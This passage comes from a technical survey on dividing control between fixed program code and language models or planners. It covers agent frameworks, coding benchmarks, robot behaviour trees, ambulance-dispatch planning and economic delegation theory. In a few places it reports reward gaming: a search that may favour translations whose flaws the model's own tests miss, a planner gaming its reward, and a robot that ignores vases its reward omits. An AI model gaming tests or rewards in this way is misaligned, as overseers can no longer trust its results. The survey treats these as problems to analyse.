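For every strategy, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. Beam search over both whole files and single methods improved fastest. Its advantage over the runner-up, beam search over files only, had a p-value of 0.2, meaning a difference this large would turn up about one time in five even if the two were equally good. The p-values against all the other strategies, including both kinds of best-of-N, were below 0.03.

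The researchers then tested the winning strategy, beam search, on four more repositories from the same course, with 5,756 lines in total. It did better overall than global and local best-of-16 at equal cost, between about $13.50 and $39 per run.

However, self-validation is a weak measure of whether a translation is correct. The language model writes the test inputs, so they may not expose its mistakes, and a search for high scores will tend to select translations with mistakes that the tests don't expose. The branchpoints before the test-writing calls may make this worse, because the search could also favour easy tests, which would be a mild case of specification gaming.

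The evidence on programming effort is more direct. Adding search to the translation agent, whose core had 597 lines, took 75 new lines with EnCompass and 423 without it. The version without EnCompass also needed 20 new functions instead of one and changed the indentation of 189 existing lines. Across this agent and two much smaller ones, EnCompass reduced the code added or changed by a factor of three to six. The researchers wrote both versions of each agent themselves. They note that the programmer still has to place the branchpoints, find useful scores for unfinished runs and choose a good search algorithm.

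### Separating the program, the search and the examples

Laurent and Platzer (2025), in *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software*, take the separation further in what they call *oracular programming*. An oracular program has three parts:

- a *strategy*, which is a program with choice points that a language model settles when the program runs;
- a *search policy*, which determines how to explore the resulting tree and how to put the questions to the language model;
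- *demonstrations*, which are examples of good and bad answers.

One of their strategies has a language model write a candidate program for a given specification, estimate how likely the program is to be correct, and write a formal proof that it is. Ordinary code then checks the proof. The search policy can use the estimate to decide which candidates to spend more effort on, but a candidate is accepted only if its proof is valid. The search may find nothing, or may not find the shortest or fastest program, but any program it returns meets the specification.

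A programmer can change the search policy without changing the strategy. This is hard to achieve with a single search tree. Suppose a search looks four choices deep, and the programmer replaces one question with a small program that asks three. The search would then stop too early. Laurent and Platzer's language keeps the small program's tree separate, so the outer search still counts the program as one choice.

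Language models often do better if the request includes a few worked examples, or demonstrations, but these can go out of date unnoticed when the program changes. Laurent and Platzer attach each example to a test that follows its answers through the strategy's tree. For the mail robot, an example might answer "who is next?" with "Craig". If the programmer later changes the question to "which two people should share the next trip?", the old answer no longer fits, the test fails, and the programmer knows which example to repair.

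### The case for program control

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that code should control the workflow whenever its structure is known. Their example is an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A loop in code visits all eight every time. A language model that runs the loop itself may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop too soon.

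Small error rates add up over a long task. If the language model makes each decision correctly 99% of the time, it has a 61% chance of making 50 decisions without a mistake, but only a 13% chance of making 200. Qi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model reduces these errors but can't remove the problem.

The calculation treats every mistake as permanent, though. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its chance of making 200 decisions without leaving a mistake unrepaired rises to 82%. Program control guarantees that the agent summarises eight pages, but some of the summaries may still be wrong.

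The second argument for LLM-as-Code is that the language model has less text to read. When the model is in control, the record of the work grows with every step, and language models reason less well over long inputs. In LLM-as-Code, each call receives only the chain of calls that led to it and short summaries of finished calls.

The program can still leave many choices to the language model. It can prompt the model to pick the next stage and branch on the answer, or let the model explore freely inside a loop with a fixed maximum number of steps. Qi and colleagues accept that an agent controlled by the model may be better suited to tasks with no known structure, such as open-ended research.

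They tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a set of tasks that an agent performs on a computer desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it solved 86.8% of the tasks in 15 steps. The public leaderboard gives 72.1% for the same language model with up to 100 steps:

| Type of task | LLM-as-Code, 15 steps | Leaderboard, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 93.5% | 78.5% |
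| Several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100% | 91.7% |
| "Overall" | 86.8% | 72.1% |

The researchers took the right-hand column from the leaderboard. They did not rerun their own agent with only the control of the loop changed, so its prompts, its tools or the task knowledge built into its program may explain part of the difference.

The overall figures also seem to cover different tasks. The agent was built for the three types listed, but the leaderboard's figure apparently includes others. Holo3, the best earlier system in the comparison, leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.3 points overall but by at most 4.1 in any of the three types. That couldn't happen if the overall figure were an average of those three. The gains of 8 to 20 points within each type are therefore a better guide than the totals.

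*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for work with strict procedures. In one example, a server runs out of memory, and an expert's program compares the memory figures with a fixed threshold to decide which data to collect next. The language model interprets the data but never chooses the next step.

A language model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, such as "don't repeat a restaurant", but it can't get around a guard, such as a line of code that rejects any restaurant already in the plan.

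On TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips under many constraints, their agent produced an acceptable plan in 35.56% of cases. The previous best system, ATLAS, reached 18.00% with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their agent broke 11 constraints, compared with 275 for ATLAS. These counts may not be directly comparable, because the ATLAS figure is per 1,000 tasks and 35.56% can't come from a single run over 1,000 tasks. The two systems also differ in much more than who controls the workflow. Even with the guards, nearly two thirds of the new agent's plans failed.

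### Checking the result instead of the route

A programmer can also let the language model choose freely for a while, then check what it produces. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, describe a bounded region in which the agent may take any route and use any of its permitted tools. Its work counts only as a draft until it passes an exit check. Before the agent starts, the programmer sets the conditions for passing, which can include tests, security rules or approval by a person.

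Two runs may then produce different code without harm, provided the code is the same in the respects that matter to later steps. For a software change, these might be its tested behaviour, the interfaces it affects and the other software it depends on.

An exit check comes too late for irreversible actions. A language model could freely plan the mail robot's whole round and submit the plan for checking, but the program has to check who is standing in front of the robot before the robot hands over the mail.

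Mandl and colleagues illustrate their design but do not test it. They cite Dhage's measurements of how consistently agents behave when they repeat a task. Restricting an agent to fixed stages, forcing its choice of tools and checking its output had mixed effects on consistency. Most set-ups became fully repeatable only when the program also checked the format of the agent's plan before the agent used any tools.

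### The case for letting the language model decide

Zhening Li, who led the work on EnCompass, has also led work on the opposite approach. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JAZ, a framework built around a single instruction called invoke. Invoke works like a function with no code inside. When a program calls it, the language model writes the missing code, runs it piece by piece and reads the results. This code can call invoke again to start another agent for part of the work.

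Everything the language model has seen, including its instructions and the record of its earlier steps, is also stored in variables that its code can use. An agent can therefore search its own history or pass all of it to another agent without copying it out.

The researchers tested JAZ on StuLife, a simulated university semester with 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Of the 939 tasks that count towards the score, 207 require a fact that the agent learned more than 50 tasks earlier. All the agents used the same small language model, GPT-5.4 nano:

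| Agent | Passed, tasks with distant facts | Passed, all scored tasks | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAZ | 69.9% | 72.6% | $18.30 |
| Letta, with a purpose-built memory system | 61.8% | 70.9% | $42.10 |
| Similar agent without the extra variables | 32.0% | 60.0% | $13.10 |

One exam question depended on a lecture from 497 tasks earlier. JAZ's agent searched the full record for the exact names in the question and found the lecture. Letta's search tool looked for similar text and returned material about other topics with similar names. Its designers had fixed the search method, which didn't suit this question. LLM-as-Code might also have had trouble, since it passes on only summaries of finished work, and a summary could easily omit the detail the exam asks about.

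The second test, AppWorld, has 417 tasks involving everyday apps, and the agents could learn from feedback as they worked. JAZ completed 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 69.9% for ACE, which revises its instructions in a fixed cycle designed by people. The 4.3-point difference may be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 times its standard error over six runs of each. JAZ also cost less, at $20.90 against $30.60.

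JAZ's agents had more guidance than "minimal" might suggest. In both tests, a guard in the code kept the agent working if it tried to stop before attempting every task. On StuLife, the program also warned the agent when its input was getting too long and showed it a code template for handing over to a new agent. The researchers designed this procedure, so some of the design had moved from the program into the prompt. EnCompass and JAZ don't contradict each other, because EnCompass is meant only for workflows that a programmer can write down, and the two papers share no tests.

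### Do stronger models need less structure?

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) repaired software with a fixed pipeline, so the language model never chose what to do next. This pipeline could beat the open-source agents of the day. The language model first narrowed down the location of the fault, from files to functions to lines. It then wrote several possible repairs, along with tests that reproduced the fault. Finally, the program ran the tests and selected a repair.

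Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, at about $0.70 each. No open-source agent had done better. Xia and colleagues argued that the language models of the time were easily confused when they had many actions to choose from and were bad at noticing their own mistakes. Both weaknesses could shrink as models improve. The researchers also found that the problem description contained the exact solution in 4.3% of cases, lacked essential information in 10%, and suggested a misleading solution in 5%.

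In later comparisons, whether a pipeline or an agent does better depends on the task. *OmniCode* (2026) compared Aider, which it classes as a pipeline, with SWE-Agent, where the language model chooses its actions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both, SWE-Agent did better in most programming languages and on most kinds of task, though Aider did about as well on simpler kinds. Xia and colleagues had counted Aider among the agents, so the boundary between the two styles isn't sharp.

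On the simpler job of writing a single missing piece of code, the agent's loop can hinder the model. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a language model trained as a software agent that needed up to 75 steps in its loop to do about as well as it did without the loop.

Fixed pipelines may also help train agents. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that training a language model on the separate stages of a pipeline made its later training as an agent more stable and efficient. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that practice within the Agentless framework improved results when the model later chose its own steps.

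Unlike these studies, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) varies the strength of the language model. Starace registered his predictions before testing five models from three companies on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web searches and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a full plan first, and a third gave it separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing.

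Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus, the most capable of the Claude models, gained the most from structure. On the easier tasks, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap.

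Some of these gaps may have other causes. The scaffold without a planning stage used different web tools from the other two. A software defect interrupted many of the Claude runs, and the gaps of 22 and 28 points exclude the affected attempts. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gaps to 10 and 14 points. The models' extended reasoning was switched off throughout, and it might have replaced some of the planning the scaffolds supplied.

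*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) examines more closely why supplied procedures help. Its tests included ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. One agent used the same instructions in every environment. The other had procedures written for these games, which covered how to organise its notes by level and attempt and when to restart, but didn't reveal any of the games' rules. The specialised agent did better, even with GPT-5.6 Sol.

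Rodionov then moved one decision from the language model to the program. The general agent's description of the games already explained when to restart, but now a script restarted the game whenever it was over. This recovered roughly 34% to 60% of the specialised agent's advantage. The agent apparently hadn't applied the written rule well enough, which is the problem Qiu and colleagues describe with rules in prompts. However, Rodionov didn't hold computation equal, so extra work by the language model may account for some of the gain.

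A scaffold can also prevent a language model from finding solutions it could otherwise find. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 of the 300 problems, but at least one of the five solved 184. The 37 problems that only other scaffolds solved resemble a constraint loss, because the same language model could solve them under a different program. Some of this difference may be due to luck, since five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems in total than one run.

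Giving agents more structure doesn't always improve their results. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents selected training examples for another model. Light guidance made their results more consistent but didn't improve the best one. Heavy guidance changed the results considerably, and whether they got better or worse depended on how the guidance was designed.

None of the comparisons here tests the same fixed pipeline and the same free agent with increasingly strong language models, so we can't tell whether the advantage Agentless had in 2024 was bound to disappear. Starace's and Rodionov's results are evidence that models as strong as those of 2026 can still benefit from some supplied structure.

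### Language models in robot programs

Robot researchers often combine language models with *behaviour trees*. A behaviour tree is a control program that the robot runs through many times in quick succession, starting at the top and going from left to right. Some of its nodes are actions or tests, and others set the order in which these run. For example, a "sequence" node runs its parts one after another, and a "fallback" node tries the next part if the previous one fails.

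*Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program-in-control design. The tree fixes the order of the behaviours and the conditions under which each may run. The language model interprets what the user wants, and the tree activates the matching behaviour if the robot's sensors and current state permit it.

Other researchers have the language model write the tree. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026), it also writes the Python code for the individual actions. The language model therefore does the programmer's job before the robot moves, and the robot can then follow the tree without querying the language model at every step.

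A finished tree is also easier to check than decisions made while the robot is running. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which generates trees for groups of robots, points out that software can reject a tree that contains an action not on the approved list. For the mail robot, this check would catch a tree with an invented action such as "open Ray's desk", but it would accept one that hands both men's mail to the receptionist, because that tree uses only approved actions.

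## How can a designer decide what to fix and what to leave open?

A robot with a partly written program can fall short of the best possible behaviour because the program excludes that behaviour, because the planner or learner fails to find the best policy the program allows, or because the planner's model or reward is wrong. Leaving fewer choices open in the program affects each of these losses differently, so a designer has to weigh them against one another.

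### Splitting the shortfall

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy, measured by what the designer really wants and how the world really works. Four policies matter:

- π\* is the best policy of all;
- π_P is the best policy that the program allows;
- π_M is the policy that the program allows and that scores highest under the planner's model and reward;
- π_R is the policy the robot ends up with.

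The total shortfall is then

V(π\*) − V(π_R) = [V(π\*) − V(π_P)] + [V(π_P) − V(π_M)] + [V(π_M) − V(π_R)]

The brackets contain, in order, the constraint loss, the loss from a wrong model or reward, and the loss from imperfect search or learning. Only the last can be negative, which can happen when a planner overlooks a way to game its reward and settles on something better.

Three versions of the mail program show how the parts vary. Suppose Ray's and Craig's offices are one minute apart, each man is either in all day or out all day, and the planner wrongly treats every visit to Ray as an independent chance of finding him. The best policy takes both bundles on one trip and is worth 35.3. Suppose also that planning for shared trips takes two extra minutes, and that the robot loses 1.25 points for each minute it waits.

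| Program | Constraint loss | Wrong model | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trips, one attempt each | 4.05 | 0 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Separate trips, second attempt allowed for Ray | 4.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Shared trips allowed, one attempt each | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The number of open choices is a poor guide by itself to what a designer should fix, because allowing a second attempt makes things worse while allowing shared trips makes them better.

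Tightening a program can never reduce the constraint loss, as the earlier proof showed. It usually reduces the loss from search, because the planner has fewer policies to compare. It often reduces the loss from a wrong model too, but it can also increase it. Suppose a program allows policies truly worth 30, 24 and 20, and the model estimates their values as 30, 24 and 25. The planner picks the policy worth 30. If the designer deletes that policy, the planner picks the one worth 20, because the model overestimates it. The deletion adds 6 points of constraint loss, because the best remaining policy is worth 24, and another 4 points because the model's error now affects the decision.

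If a program leaves the planner no choices, the only loss is constraint loss, because errors in the model can't affect decisions that are already fixed. Removing every constraint eliminates that loss but leaves the other two in full. The best program is often between these extremes, because the first constraints a designer thinks of tend to exclude useless behaviour, such as driving to an office without any mail. These constraints save a lot of search without adding constraint loss, while later ones are more likely to exclude something good.

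This pattern is only a tendency. A designer should write down the whole procedure if the best one is obvious, and can leave everything to the planner if the problem is small and the model accurate. In a simulated grid world called Tileworld, Simari and Parsons compared MDP planning with a belief-desire-intention agent, which commits to a goal and follows a plan for it. Even approximate solutions of the MDP did better than the agent in small versions of this world.

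### Five ways to dispatch an ambulance

*Decision Making in Uncertain Real-World Domains Using DT-Golog* (Soutchanski, Pham and Mylopoulos, 2006) compares several designs on a much larger problem, drawn from the London Ambulance Service. Each design pairs a program with a reward function. The service's failed attempt to computerise its dispatching is a well-known case study in software engineering. The details and figures below come from Pham's thesis, which revises and extends the study.

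The service wanted its ambulances to reach 95% of incidents within 11 minutes of setting off, and half of them within 8 minutes. Pham's model has three regions of 10 by 10 city blocks, each with a base, a hospital and ten ambulances. Each of the 30 ambulances can be in any of 300 blocks, and each block may or may not have a request waiting. That makes 300³⁰ × 2³⁰⁰ states, or more than 10¹⁶⁴. (The thesis prints the first factor as 30³⁰⁰, apparently by mistake.)

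The main decision is which ambulance to send. Crews drive more slowly outside their home region and work more slowly if they have not rested since their last call. Radio contact with an ambulance on the road sometimes fails.

One design leaves no choices open and imitates the human dispatchers. It never sends an ambulance across a regional border. It prefers a rested crew at the base, unless the base is more than two blocks farther from the incident than the nearest free ambulance.

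The other four designs combine two programs with two reward functions. One program has the planner choose an ambulance for one request at a time. The other has it choose ambulances for two requests together whenever two are waiting and two ambulances are free. The simpler reward function depends on the chance of arriving within 11 minutes, calculated from distance alone. The fuller one also accounts for tired crews and unfamiliar streets.

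Pham ran each design in a simulator five times at each of five levels of demand, with about 300 requests per run. He judged the designs by the percentage of ambulances that took more than 11 minutes, including any wait for a free ambulance. Because this measure is separate from the rewards, it allows a fair comparison between designs that maximise different things.

| Average time between requests | Fixed rules | One request, simple reward | Two requests, simple reward | One request, fuller reward | Two requests, fuller reward |
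|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 70% | 63% | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| 75 seconds | 54% | 63% | 78% | 30% | 25% |
| 90 seconds | 40% | 42% | 44% | 11% | 11% |
| 120 seconds | 33% | 36% | 40% | 9% | 7% |
| 150 seconds | 30% | 35% | 33% | 7% | 6% |

Correcting the reward made the largest difference. When requests came every 75 seconds, the correction cut late arrivals from 63% to 30% for the program that planned one request at a time. It hardly helped that program when requests came every minute, probably because most late arrivals then involved a wait for a free ambulance.

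Planning two requests together clearly helped only at the busiest level, and only with the fuller reward. At 75 seconds, the difference between 30% and 25% is small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about 11 and 9 points. With the simple reward, planning two requests together made results much worse at the two busiest levels. Pham connects this with *look-ahead pathology*, in which a planner with a wrong value function does worse when it looks further ahead. Both programs allow practically the same dispatches, so the comparison concerns search much more than constraints, and it shows that a more thorough search increased the damage from a wrong reward.

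The fixed rules beat the one-request planner with the simple reward by 2 to 9 points at four of the five levels, but did worse at the busiest level, though Pham writes that they did better overall. The rules included knowledge about tired crews and regional borders that the simple reward lacked, much as the guard on Ray's visits included knowledge about absences. When this knowledge was added to the reward, the planner beat the fixed rules at every level.

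No design met the 95% target. The closest figure is the 6% in the bottom right of the table, but the individual runs in the thesis's appendix average 9.1% for that case. Only the two designs with the fuller reward reached half the incidents within 8 minutes, and only when requests were at least 90 seconds apart.

Both rewards share a flaw that may partly explain the 8-minute results. The thesis gives a travel time of 100 seconds per block for emergency trips near home. At that speed, a rested crew earns almost exactly 100 points for any trip of up to six blocks and almost nothing for seven. The planner therefore scores an ambulance one block away almost the same as one six blocks away. A designer could add a rule that breaks such ties in favour of the nearest ambulance. The rule would not lower the value the planner calculates for the present decision, and it would probably get more ambulances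 to the scene within 8 minutes.

The results have other limits. The researchers wrote both the simulator and the fuller reward, so the reward allows for exactly the effects that the simulator includes, but a real ambulance service would have others. The appendix lists different settings from the main text, including 80 seconds per block instead of 100. Nobody could compute an optimal policy for this domain, so we can't tell how much of the remaining lateness is constraint loss.

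### Delegating to someone with different preferences

Economists have studied a similar trade-off between people. A *principal*, such as a manager, needs a decision that depends on facts only the *agent*, such as an employee, can see, but the agent has somewhat different preferences. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a problem in which the principal can't tie payments to the decision, so she commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks the one he likes best. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the theory to Holmström (1977), who solved the simplest case.

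In that case, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action y to equal θ and loses (y − θ)². The agent has a bias b and wants y to equal θ + b. For example, θ could be the ideal time for the mail robot to wait at a closed door, on a scale where 1 means ten minutes. A planner with a bias of 0.1 would make the robot wait a minute too long.

If the principal allows everything, the agent always chooses θ + b and she loses b². If she fixes the action, the best choice is ½, with an average loss of 1/12. She can also set a cap c and allow any action up to it. The agent then chooses θ + b while this is below the cap, and otherwise chooses c. Her average loss is

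L(c) = b² × (c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= b² × (c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The slope of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b, so the best cap is 1 − b. The loss is then b² − (4/3)b³.

With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and the agent reaches it whenever θ is above 0.8. Those states average 0.9, so the cap is the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had reached it. Holmström proved that for b below ½, no other set of permitted actions does better.

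| Bias b | Full freedom | Cap at 1 − b | Fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the cap is only slightly better than full freedom, and fixing the action is about ten times worse than the cap. When the bias is large, full freedom is nearly twice as bad as fixing the action, but the cap is still better than both. When b is ½ or more, the principal should fix the action.

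Alonso and Matouschek show that a continuous range of permitted actions is best when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Ball and Gao describe a result by Melumad and Shibano (1991) in which the bias depends strongly on the state and the best set of permitted actions contains only two. It can therefore be reasonable for a program to offer the planner two quite different alternatives, with nothing in between.

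### Where a planner differs from an employee

Unlike a manager, who can't edit an employee's preferences, a designer can edit the planner's reward function. If she knows that the planner always waits a minute too long, she should correct the reward, which removes the loss. A cap is useful when she doesn't know the error well enough to correct it.

Suppose the planner's bias is either +b or −b, with equal probability, and the designer doesn't know which. The average error is zero, so shifting the reward in either direction doesn't help, but she can limit the planner to actions between b and 1 − b. A planner with bias +b never chooses an action below b, so only the upper limit affects it. Likewise, only the lower limit affects a planner with bias −b. The loss is again b² − (4/3)b³, the same as if she had known the direction of the error.

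A program can also make its limits depend on what the robot observes, whereas the principal in the model has to choose one set for all states. If a guard can test whether the ideal wait is above or below five minutes, the designer can set a separate cap for each case. With b = 0.1, the caps are 0.4 and 0.9, and the average loss falls from 0.0087 to 0.0073.

The model also leaves out the effort of thinking. Ball and Gao study a related problem, in which the agent must spend effort to learn the state. The principal may then forbid the action the agent would choose if he knew nothing, which gives him a reason to find out more. She may even prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because she can punish the biased agent's ignorance with less harm to herself. The designer of a planner doesn't need to encourage it to search, because she decides how long it searches. She needs constraints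 that make the search smaller, and the standard theory of delegation doesn't count that as a benefit.

### Gaps in contracts and in rewards

The delegation model assumes that everyone knows which states are possible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the fact that people usually don't. A contract is *incomplete* if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, spelling out each case takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

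Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because customs and laws supply the missing terms and she knows roughly what those terms are. They propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

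In a partial program, the designer can specify how the agent should act as well as what it should achieve. Rules about how to act sometimes cover cases she never imagined, as the delivery program did with the receptionist. A rule that boxes must be carried along a marked lane would protect vases outside the lane, but not a vase that somebody put down inside it.

One objection to the comparison is that an employee has her own interests before she signs a contract, whereas DTGolog's planner only maximizes the reward the designer specifies. Much of contract theory concerns how to motivate the employee, for example with bonuses or the threat of a lawsuit. If the planner's reward is wrong, the designer has made a mistake and can correct it without anyone's consent. The objection weakens the case for borrowing remedies that work through incentives, but it doesn't affect the argument about gaps,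 because a designer can't list every circumstance any more than an employer can.

### What is one choice point worth?

Pham describes a common rule in robotics. Programmers write the subtasks they can solve explicitly and efficiently, and leave the rest to a planner. He applied it to Sony's robot dog AIBO, which had to find its way through a three-by-three grid of rooms to one with a pink ball. The planner chose the sequence of rooms, and hand-written procedures found each door and walked the robot through it. In eight trials, the robot crossed between one and four doors and took about 96 seconds per door. Pham didn't test another division of the work, so the trials show only that this one was workable.

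The rule doesn't settle cases where the programmer could write a decent procedure but the planner might do better. A designer can estimate what such a choice is worth. Take the order of deliveries to Ray and Craig, with separate trips. Suppose that Ray is in with probability 0.8 on half of all days and 0.3 on the rest, and that the robot can tell which kind of day it is from his calendar. The best fixed order is Ray first:

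- Ray always first: (31.25 + 18.75) / 2 = 25
- Order left open: (31.25 + 20.25) / 2 = 25.75

The choice point adds 0.75 points per round if planning takes no time and the calendar is right. The robot loses 1 point on average for each minute it waits in the mailroom, so leaving the choice open lowers the score if the planner needs more than 45 extra seconds. A programmer deciding where to put branch points in a language-model agent can do the same calculation with the price of the extra calls.

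The calendar may also be wrong. The robot loses 3.5 points if the calendar makes a good day look bad and sends it to Craig first, and 1.5 if a bad day looks good and it goes to Ray first. When the calendar is equally likely to be wrong on good and bad days, each percentage point of error lowers the average score by 0.025 points per round. If it is wrong on more than 30% of days, the designer should fix the order.
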